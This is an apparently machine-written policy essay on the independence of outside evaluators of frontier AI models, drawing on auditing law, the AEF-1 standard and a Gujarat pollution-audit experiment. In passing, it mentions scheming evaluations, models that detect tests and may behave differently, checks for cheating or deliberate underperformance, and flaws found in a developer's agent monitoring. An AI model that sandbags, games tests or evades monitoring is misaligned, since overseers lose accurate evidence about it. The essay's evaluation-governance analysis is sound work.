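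Many evaluators already warn readers against treating their work as approval. UK AISI wrote that the science was too young for certification, and METR included a warning in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two reasons for evaluating models, to understand what they can do and to try out arrangements for outside testing, but does not list approving them for release.

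Apollo includes the limits of its finding in the finding itself. It "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison, so readers can see that Apollo looked and that its standard was relative. In December 2025, it made a stronger claim about GPT-5.2, judging that model unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. A reader told only that Apollo Research tested both models would miss this difference.

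Relative findings can miss a gradual rise in risk when each new model is compared with recent ones. If "substantially higher" meant a 20% increase in risk, four successive models could each stay just below that limit while the risk roughly doubled, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Apollo uses several earlier models as baselines, which reduces this problem. Keeping one old model in every comparison would reduce it further.

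Disclaimers also tend to appear only in the evaluator's report, while customers read the developer's announcement. The developer can quote the favourable sentence and leave out the rest. Evaluators therefore cannot solve the problem by writing more carefully, and developers have to take some of the responsibility.

### Lessons from auditing and investment law

Accountants word their conclusions according to how much work they have done. In a full audit, they offer "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and state an opinion that the accounts are fair. In a review, which involves less work, they offer "limited assurance" and say only that nothing came to their attention suggesting the accounts were wrong. Apollo's "did not find evidence" resembles the wording of a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries'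 standards.

This careful wording has not stopped people from expecting too much. Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have studied the "audit expectation gap", the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver. For example, some investors expect an audit to catch every fraud or guarantee that a company will survive. In 1993 the researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap into expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, reasonable expectations that professional standards do not require auditors to meet, and failures to follow existing standards.

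Clearer disclaimers help only when readers expect too much of an evaluation. No evaluator can prove that a model will never cause harm, so it makes sense for a disclaimer to explain why. But readers can reasonably expect the evaluator to test the version on sale. If it tested an older version, a new test is a better remedy than a disclaimer, which may only make the weak test easier to defend.

US investment law restricts the claims of advisers, who benefit if clients mistake registration for government approval. Section 208(a) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids registered advisers to state or imply that the government has sponsored, recommended or approved them, or has judged their abilities. Under section 208(b), they may still say they are registered if this is true and they do not misrepresent what registration means.

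Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could say that a named evaluator had tested its model, but could say that the evaluator had approved it only if the evaluator had published that conclusion. The rule would need to go further than section 208, because "tested by" can suggest approval even when it is true. Requiring developers to state the main result and its limits wherever they mention the evaluator would prevent that impression. A regulator could then enforce the rule by comparing the developer's claim with the evaluator's public statement.

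Kalkar and colleagues' table of American laws and bills on independent verification, current to October 2026, lists no such rule, but it only summarises each measure, so such a rule could still exist. California's SB 53, which is not in the table, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. US consumer law also bans deceptive commercial claims in general. Either might apply to a developer that invented an approval, but a true statement that encourages readers to infer approval would be harder to challenge.

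SB 53 also requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, so developers will make more statements about participation. Those statements may soon have legal effects too, because companies that pass verification under Connecticut's pilot scheme can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. This makes it more important to define "verified" precisely. Until there is a specific rule, evaluators could agree on a short summary with the developer in advance and require the developer to use it whenever it mentions their work.

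### Rewriting the phrase for a board

Suppose a hospital's board is considering software that drafts letters for patients who are going home. The supplier says that the underlying model was "tested by an outside evaluator". A fuller statement, with invented details, might read:

> Between 3 and 21 August, the evaluator tested only whether version 4.2 of the model would help a person without security training break into a hospital network. The evaluator ran this AAL-1 assessment through an API with the model's safeguards switched off. The model gave no effective help in 300 attempts, so the true rate is probably below 1% for similar attempts. In 36 of them, it showed signs of detecting the test, and it may behave differently in use. The evaluator did not test the letter-writing software or the accuracy of medical text. It relied on the developer's statement that version 4.2 is the version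 on sale. The result does not cover later versions or new tools. The developer chose and paid the evaluator. The evaluator has not found that the model is safe.

The board can rely on this because it can see what the result supports. It has some evidence that the model would not help an untrained intruder. It also knows that nobody has checked whether the letters list the right medicines, which matters more for this purchase. It can ask the supplier to confirm the version number in the contract and have its own doctors check a sample of letters before deciding.

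The statement covers most of what OpenAI recommends evaluators report, including the claim under test, the system and the number of attempts. A technical appendix should add the model's tools and computing budget, and how the evaluator checked for cheating or deliberate underperformance. The board can decide without those details, but its advisers may need them.

### How much caution to print

Too many caveats can make readers ignore a sound result and reject a system worth buying. General warnings are especially harmful because evaluators can attach them to every report. "No test can guarantee safety" is true of both a careful three-month study and a careless test done in an afternoon, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. A specific caveat such as "We tested an older version" does help readers distinguish one evaluation from another. Evaluators should put caveats that could change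 a reader's decision beside the result, and the rest in an appendix.

Evaluators can also admit that a measurement is weak and still give a clear judgement. One of METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is nearly useless. But METR also said plainly that it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research and development, and explained that it based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI supplied. Readers could therefore use the conclusion while knowing that it depended partly on the developer's figures.

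Decision-makers can also use a result while allowing for its uncertainty. Apollo Research (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice requires developers to include safety margins for the limits of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a company that normally restricts models that succeed in 5% of simulated attacks might lower that threshold to 2% when the evaluator had only a week.

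A single assurance level is easier to read than a long list of caveats, but it hides which risks the auditor examined. Two models could both carry "AAL-1" even if one auditor examined only cyberattacks and the other only biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors could give a finding and a level for each area they examined and mark the rest "not examined". For the model in the hospital example, the entry for misuse would read "no effective help with network intrusion, AAL-1", and the other three would read "not examined".

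## Rules on who may evaluate

Disclosure leaves an evaluator's ties in place, and readers often make too little allowance for them. Rules on who may evaluate are meant to remove those ties by barring certain people and organisations from certain evaluations. Most of the rules proposed for AI come from financial auditing. They work best on financial ties, because shares and fees leave records. They work less well on career ties, and hardly at all on friendship or shared beliefs.

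### The threat behind each rule

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may lose money by publishing an unfavourable report. The usual remedy is recusal, which means keeping that person out of the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* endorses the version in AEF-1, under which nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member hold direct equity. Direct holdings give an evaluator much more to lose than indirect ones. If an unfavourable report lowered a developer's share price by 5%, someone with $200,000 in its shares would lose $10,000. Someone with $200,000 in an index fund that has 1% of its money in the developer would lose $100, which is unlikely to change what anyone writes. The rule includes family members because couples usually share their money, and because an evaluator could otherwise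 avoid it by giving the shares to a spouse.

Contingent payment gives evaluators a reason to prefer one finding even if they have no ownership stake. A bonus for a favourable report does this, but so does paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid. In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 safety claims were sound. Suppose an evaluator paid a bounty for each failure approves only 60% of the sound claims and 10% of the unsound ones. It would expose 270 of the 300 unsound claims, more than the independent evaluator's 210. But it would also criticise 280 sound claims, so 51% of the claims it criticised would be sound, compared with 25% for the independent evaluator. The problem is smaller when anyone can check the reported failure, which is why software companies can safely pay bounties for security bugs.

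Evaluators can earn more from advisory work than from evaluations, and they may end up judging the results of their own advice. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly states that organisations that place evaluators inside a developer should have no "other significant commercial business" with it. Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture would probably fail this condition because it already has a joint business group with Anthropic, unless "significant" means a large share of Accenture's total revenue.

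Banning evaluators from giving advice has a drawback, because whoever finds a flaw often knows best how to fix it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator describe the problem and what evidence would show it was fixed, but leave the fix itself to the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a cooling-off period, a wait before someone can move between evaluator and developer in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer soon has a reason to judge it favorably, and a wait of, say, a year weakens that reason by making the job more distant and less certain. Someone who has just left the developer may feel loyal to former colleagues or may be judging work they helped to do.

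Developers have their own reason to want cooling-off periods, which can help protect trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists them as one such protection when outsiders work on a developer's premises. A clause written for that purpose might stop an evaluator from joining a rival but still let the evaluated company hire them, so it would not make the evaluator more independent of that company.

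Rotation means replacing the people who evaluate a company after a set time. An evaluator who has worked with the same staff for years may accept explanations that a stranger would question, and may hesitate to contradict their own earlier report. Lead partners in American financial audits must step down after five years. Leading AI companies release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so an AI evaluator on the same schedule could assess about 30 releases before leaving. For AI, a limit on the number of consecutive evaluations would make more sense than a limit in years.

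### What AEF-1 requires

The closest thing to a common rulebook is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum. Version 1 dates from December 2025 and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with a report. METR has done this for its *Frontier Risk Report* and for a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, before the company's planned stock-market listing. In both cases, METR reported on its own compliance with a standard that at least two of its staff helped write.

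AEF-1 states each condition as a fact that should be true of a finished evaluation, with more detailed questions underneath. Its main terms on independence are:

- The developer did not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (section 2.2).
- The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4).
- As part of that disclosure, the evaluator reports equity stakes in itself, including those that a competitor of the developer holds.
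- The evaluator also says whether anyone working on the evaluation has a job at the developer, or at a direct competitor, at the same time.
- People with direct equity in the developer, in their own name or through immediate family, do not take part.

AEF-1 forbids control by the developer, excludes shareholders from the evaluation team, and requires only disclosure of most other ties. The forum's letter of September 2026 is stricter about organisations. Besides the condition on other business, it opposes any ownership or governance of embedded evaluators by frontier companies and any reward that depends on the findings. These conditions apply only to embedded evaluation, do not revise AEF-1, and bind only those who have agreed to them.

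### Gaps in AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed criticism of AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

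The largest gap is that the checklist question about employment covers only people who work for both sides at once. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman describes three cases of evaluators with ties to the companies whose work they evaluated. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "no". A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. A consultant who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce.

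These cases are weaker evidence of concealment than they may seem. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section, so a careful reader could have learned of them. The general condition in section 2.4 also arguably requires evaluators to disclose job talks, although no question mentions them. But a reader who saw only the checklist would have taken "no" as reassurance. Adding two questions, one about jobs and consulting in the past four years and one about current job talks, would fix this with almost no extra work.

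AEF-1 also restricts competitors less than it restricts the developer being evaluated. Section 2.2 would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. A milder version of this may already have happened. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns a stake, Goodfire's criticism of OpenAI deserves more scrutiny than its praise.

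Medicine has a way to manage such ties. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, they treat a tie to a competing company as relevant. A panel member with that tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

As Bak-Coleman describes it, AEF-1's rule on shares extends to a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependants, so the hypothetical sister's shares would not count. The SEC's rules for auditors define "immediate family" in the same way. But the SEC also has a wider category, "close family", which includes parents and siblings. An auditor can lose independence if a brother or sister holds a job with influence over the client's accounts. AEF-1 could use the same two categories and require recusal when an evaluator's sibling runs the company.

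Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint about ownership is that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is harder to fix because a small nonprofit can't inspect its donors' investments. The nonprofit could ask its largest donors to declare any stake in a company it evaluates, and publish their answers.

### The rules for financial auditors

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The Act added to existing SEC rules, and together they cover every threat described above.

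| Threat | Proposals for AI evaluators | Rule for auditors of US-listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Recusal for direct equity, including immediate family's | The audit team, certain senior colleagues and their immediate families may hold no direct investment in the client |
| Pay that depends on the result | Ban, whichever result it rewards | Ban on contingent fees |
| Advisory work | No advice or repairs for the evaluated company | Ban on eight named services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial IT systems; the client's audit committee must approve others in advance |
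| Moving to the client | Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a client whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit in the past year |
| Coming from the client | Cooling-off period | Former client staff may not take part in audits of periods when they worked there |
| Long familiarity | Rotation of staff | The lead and reviewing partners must step down after five years |

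Two details of the audit rules are worth copying. A company that hires its auditor as finance chief too soon loses its audit firm, which gives it a reason to wait. And an auditor who used to work for the client is barred only from auditing the period when he or she worked there. A similar rule for AI would bar a former OpenAI researcher from evaluating models that he or she helped to build, but not OpenAI's later models.

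The American accounting profession's code of conduct also covers job talks. An auditor who is discussing employment with a client must tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks end. If METR had followed such a rule in November 2026, the evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic would have had to stop work on the assessment.

### Whether those rules improved audits

The evidence on auditors' advisory work is mixed. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz compared fees from 1995 to 2000 at companies that had corrected their published accounts and at similar companies that had not. Companies that paid their auditors more to design financial IT systems or do internal audit work, both of which Sarbanes-Oxley later banned, did not have significantly more corrections. Companies that paid more for tax services, which remain legal,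 had fewer corrections, while those that paid more for unspecified other services had more.

These findings are correlations, and well-run companies may buy more tax advice. But they are consistent with the idea that auditors learn more about a client when they also do other work for it. A ban on advisory work removes some of that knowledge along with the temptation to go easy on the client, and Congress may have banned some of the wrong services.

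Rotation has better support. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Presumably the new partner notices what the old one had stopped questioning, and the old one takes more care because a successor will soon review the work. Companies may also have made more errors in those years for other reasons, but no obvious cause would follow the rotation timetable. The timing suggests that much of the benefit comes from the prospect of review by another partner.

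*SOX after Ten Years* by Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act as a whole. Financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002, but the research linking the improvement to the Act was weak. It is even harder to credit the independence rules with any rise in investors' trust, because the same Act created the PCAOB and made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Investors may have cared about any of these changes, or only about the end of a run of scandals.

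Copying these rules may not be enough to get the same results in AI evaluation. An evaluator who meets every condition in the table may still use a poor test, and AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections to catch it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar power for the body that licenses evaluators, which would re-examine a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and those that attract credible complaints. Serious or repeated faults would stop an evaluator from taking new assignments and trigger a review of its licence.

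### The law in late 2026

American states have moved faster than Congress. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of US measures as of October 2026. Details of the EU code come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and details of the White House accord come from NPR.

| Measure | Who must do what | From when | What evaluators must be or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law | 2028 | "Competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
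| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Would-be IVOs must obtain a state designation; no developer has to use one | By 2028 | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | AI auditors must join a state register | By 2029 | Registration |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | The state may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot; companies take part voluntarily | Pilot, launched by the 2026 law | Expert leadership and state approval |
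| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 (2025) | Developers that sign must ensure that outside evaluators test their models, under specified conditions | EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | "Adequately qualified", independent and external |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced July 2026) | Very large frontier developers would undergo assessment every six months | Not law | A licence through the Department of Commerce |
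| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary | "Independent" and "external" |

Most of these measures use the word "independent", but the summaries barely explain how an official would test for it. Illinois has the most specific of the enacted laws. It requires the developer to hire an auditor who is financially independent of the developer, so it can hardly forbid all payment between them. It might mean that no developer may own the auditor, or that no developer may supply too much of the auditor's income. An auditor can afford to lose a client that supplies 3% of its revenue, but not one that supplies 60%. A narrow reading of financial independence would also allow an auditor who expects to join the developer next year.

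Under California's SB 813, evaluators must demonstrate their independence to an official before they are designated. That is better than letting each developer decide who counts as independent, as the White House accord does. But developers don't have to use a designated evaluator, so a developer that dislikes the state's standard can choose someone else. Illinois requires an audit but, according to Kalkar and colleagues' table, names no authority to approve the auditor. A state that combined the two laws would require developers to hire an auditor and give them an official list to choose from.

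Ohio's HB 628 would license evaluators that are independent of the whole AI industry, and the state could withdraw a licence if that independence were compromised. This would deal with the competitor problem in AEF-1, because an evaluator that answered to any AI company could not qualify. Virginia has commissioned a study. In Congress, the Great American AI Act is a discussion draft of June 2026 under which federally licensed IVOs would carry out audits twice a year. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws.

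Legal protection affects who can evaluate as much as conflict-of-interest rules do. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models without permission risk legal threats or loss of access, and cite calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them. Without one, the researchers with the fewest ties to a developer are also the most exposed to these risks. But the draft's immunity is broad. If a licensed evaluator carelessly missed an obvious danger, the people harmed could apparently not sue the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making protection depend on following established best practice, which would keep more pressure on evaluators to do the work well.

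### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR is a useful test of all these rules because its funding policy, which bars donations from frontier companies' employees, is stricter than most. METR says its income comes mainly from charitable sources, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring loss-of-control risks.

Critics were already asking in 2023 whether METR could count as independent of Anthropic, given its links to the company through people and philanthropy. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through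 billionaires, their foundations and a "revolving door" of staff.

METR's published statements partly address doubts about its independence. In a correction about its early work, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its top priority was the science of evaluation, which it could pursue without being an auditor. METR's refusal of company money answers the suspicion that companies pay it, but not complaints about ties through marriages, old colleagues or foundations.

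The disclaimer is also harder to rely on now than it was then. According to METR's list, it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and a review of part of an Anthropic risk report in October. The assessment before Anthropic's listing followed in November. Investors and officials will treat this work as a check on Anthropic, whatever METR calls it.

A rule could address some of these ties but not others. The clearest example of a tie it could address is talks about a job, since a recusal rule like the one for accountants would have removed one evaluator from one assessment. A cooling-off rule could bar former OpenAI staff from evaluating OpenAI's systems for a year or two. METR's free access to companies' models is a benefit in kind. METR could disclose the approximate value of this access, but could not give it up without finding another way to pay for its tests.

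The 2022 grant is more awkward. Recusal would not apply, because Karnofsky did not evaluate anything, but a rule that evaluators must disclose large funders with family ties to a developer would have covered it. Under a 48-month window like the one at *PNAS*, the grant would stop counting by the end of 2026, which seems about right. The grant went to METR's parent organisation, and METR can gain nothing now by pleasing the person who approved it. The job talks were a more serious conflict than the marriage, which gets attention because it is easy to describe. The talks involved someone who was working on the evaluation and stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill at the time.

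The ties have probably not silenced METR. It wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. But these findings don't rule out that METR was gentler on other points than an evaluator from outside its circle would have been. To detect that, someone would have to compare METR's reports on Anthropic with such an evaluator's reports on the same systems.

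### Shared outlook as a conflict of interest

Kalkar and colleagues report that few people are qualified to do such evaluations, and that this pool overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. They quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which finds "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. The danger is an intellectual "monoculture", in which evaluators and company staff overlook the same things even without bribery or friendship between them.

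In a monoculture, readers who count evaluators' agreement as confirmation can become overconfident. Suppose the two independent evaluators from the earlier example both report favourably. If their mistakes are unrelated, each report triples the odds that the developer's claim is sound, so a reader who was 70% confident in the claim should become about 95% confident. If they share every blind spot, the second report adds no evidence, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 87.5%. A developer could therefore hire several evaluators with no financial conflicts of interest and still produce much less evidence than the number of reports suggests.

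A shared outlook also determines which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that most of the new laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They add that under a draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress, the government would act only on an imminent catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An error in hospital software that leaves medicines off patients' letters would fall far below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues think developers have set this focus on catastrophe. A defender could reply that catastrophes deserve priority because they are so much worse, and that developers and evaluators agree on this because both have studied the problem. That may be true, but readers whose main worry isn't catastrophe still need someone to test for other harms.

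Recusal rules cannot solve the problem of ideological conflicts. Excluding people for their beliefs would rule out nearly everyone who cared enough about AI to become an expert, and whoever enforced such a rule could use it to remove critics. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have values, and ask only that these values not determine the finding in advance. They admit that nobody yet knows how to measure ideological conflicts.

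Including evaluators with different backgrounds and views is more practical than screening them. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints, and to let them publish where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Kalkar and colleagues would add people who know the place where a system will operate, such as disabled users when the question is accessibility. Adan and colleagues note that people from the Global South rarely appear as evaluators in studies of AI's social effects. Kalkar and colleagues would also have lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks call for regulation.

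Forensic science has long struggled with experts who see what they expect to see. To check individual examiners, laboratories can slip test cases with known answers into routine work without telling the examiners. AI evaluators could do something similar with transcripts of model behaviour, and could sometimes hide which company's model produced them. Comparing grades given with and without the company's name would then show whether an evaluator graded Anthropic's models more gently when the name was visible.

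### Excluding experts or managing their conflicts

Banning evaluators who have worked at a developer would remove some conflicts of interest, but also much of the field's skill. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on whether these evaluators would withhold more flaws out of loyalty than they would find through their extra experience. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. A team of former insiders would find 80 of them, while a less experienced team with no ties would find 55 and report them all. If the insiders withheld one finding in ten out of loyalty, they would still report 72. They would have to withhold more than 31% of their findings before the other team reported more.

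These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Counting flaws may also make the insiders look better than they are, because the flaws they were most tempted to leave out could be the most serious. But the comparison shows that excluding insiders has risks too. Readers can at least try to discount for a tie they know about, but they can't allow for flaws that the evaluators lacked the skill to find.

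Shares in a developer, contingent pay, consulting contracts and current job talks make nobody a better evaluator, so banning these ties loses little. The main difficulty is that shares in a private company can be hard to sell. That will become a weaker reason for keeping them as developers list on stock exchanges and former employees can sell more easily. Past employment is different because it brings useful knowledge as well as possible loyalty. A total ban on former employees would exclude a lot of expertise. A narrower ban, covering the systems that the person worked on and perhaps the first year after leaving, would provide most of the same benefit.

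Former employees could also follow the cardiologists' rule and join the discussion but not vote. They would suggest where to look and explain how the company works, and colleagues with no ties to it would decide what the findings meant. A loyal adviser could still steer the team away from a problem without the voters ever knowing they had missed it. An evaluator can reduce that risk by letting colleagues with no ties choose some of the tests.

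Small evaluators will find these rules harder to follow than large evaluators will. An audit firm with thousands of staff can replace a partner who has a conflict, but METR's first assessment inside Anthropic used one person for three weeks. If a team that small has to recuse its only specialist in monitoring systems, the evaluation may not happen. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small organisation rely on written procedures and conflict declarations instead of a compliance department. They would also let several organisations combine their experts, with one organisation remaining accountable, so an evaluator could borrow an expert who has no conflict from another organisation.

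Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028, and by then there may be too few qualified people without past ties to developers. If the state required such independence from the start, developers might have to hire auditors with little experience. Kalkar and colleagues favour training, certification and requirements that tighten as the field matures. Under that approach, a regulator could immediately ban ties that give evaluators no relevant skills, then lengthen cooling-off periods as more people qualify. It would need to publish the timetable in advance so that evaluators could not delay the stricter rules indefinitely.

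## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that holds no shares in a developer and earns a fixed fee may still have a financial reason to report favourably, because the developer decides whether to hire it again. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 whatever it finds, and the evaluator keeps $100,000 after costs. If the evaluator's chance of being rehired is 90% after a favourable report and 40% after an unfavourable one, a favourable report adds $50,000 to its expected profit next year.

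Even if evaluators ignore this incentive, those with the most lenient methods will end up with most of the work if developers keep rehiring them. Refusing payment doesn't solve the problem. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can still promote the findings they like by choosing who gets access and what to feature in system cards.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most direct evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid factories' environmental auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

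Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams already had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

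These rules did not make the audits reliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common plant in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

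- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment at a fixed fee.** Auditors received about $900 per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants themselves, so they had no business to win from them.
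- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Paying auditors for accuracy is a form of contingent payment, but it doesn't reward one finding over another. An auditor could earn the top rate for reporting that a plant was clean or that it was dirty, as long as the report was true.

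### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. About 29% of those auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, while the re-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of their dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where 19% of the re-checks fell. Readings in that range let a plant pass without reporting suspiciously low pollution.

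The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

By these figures, if auditors never invented a violation, those under the usual system passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed. A favourable report therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, only slightly better than the dependent evaluator's 1.36 in the earlier example. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14% of such readings, and the ratio rose to about 7.

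Plants responded to the more truthful reports by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. The estimate drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were real. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

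The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

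### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. An assigned auditor whose work wasn't re-checked could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An assigned auditor also needs a fee that covers the cost of taking measurements.

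There is some evidence about individual parts of the package. Auditors' pollution readings under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay made a difference. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after the colleges had re-checked their work there. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the package as a whole but not for random assignment alone.

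Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but by 2019 it had not started on-site re-checks. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose them either. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports whether the audits have stayed accurate without re-checks. Two other states considered the reform but did not adopt it. They had no system of compulsory outside audits to improve, and most governments that want to reform AI evaluation don't have one either.

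### What would carry over to AI

AI evaluators, too, would have less reason to please a developer that couldn't replace them, but random assignment would be harder. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. AI has far fewer private evaluators, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they often focus on particular risks. A lottery among all of them might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. Restricting it to evaluators qualified in cybersecurity might leave only three, and conflicts of interest could rule out two of those.

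Assigning evaluators at random would help somewhat, even if there were only a few. Suppose one of three evaluators approves 70% of unsound safety claims and the other two approve 30%. A developer with an unsound claim could choose the most lenient evaluator and have a 70% chance of approval. With random assignment, its chance falls to about 43%. But with so few evaluators, each would work with the same developers repeatedly, so an evaluator might still avoid upsetting a company whose cooperation it will need again.

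Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client, as AI evaluators often do. They note that reputation gives auditors a stronger incentive to do good work when there are few of them, but that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without regulation.

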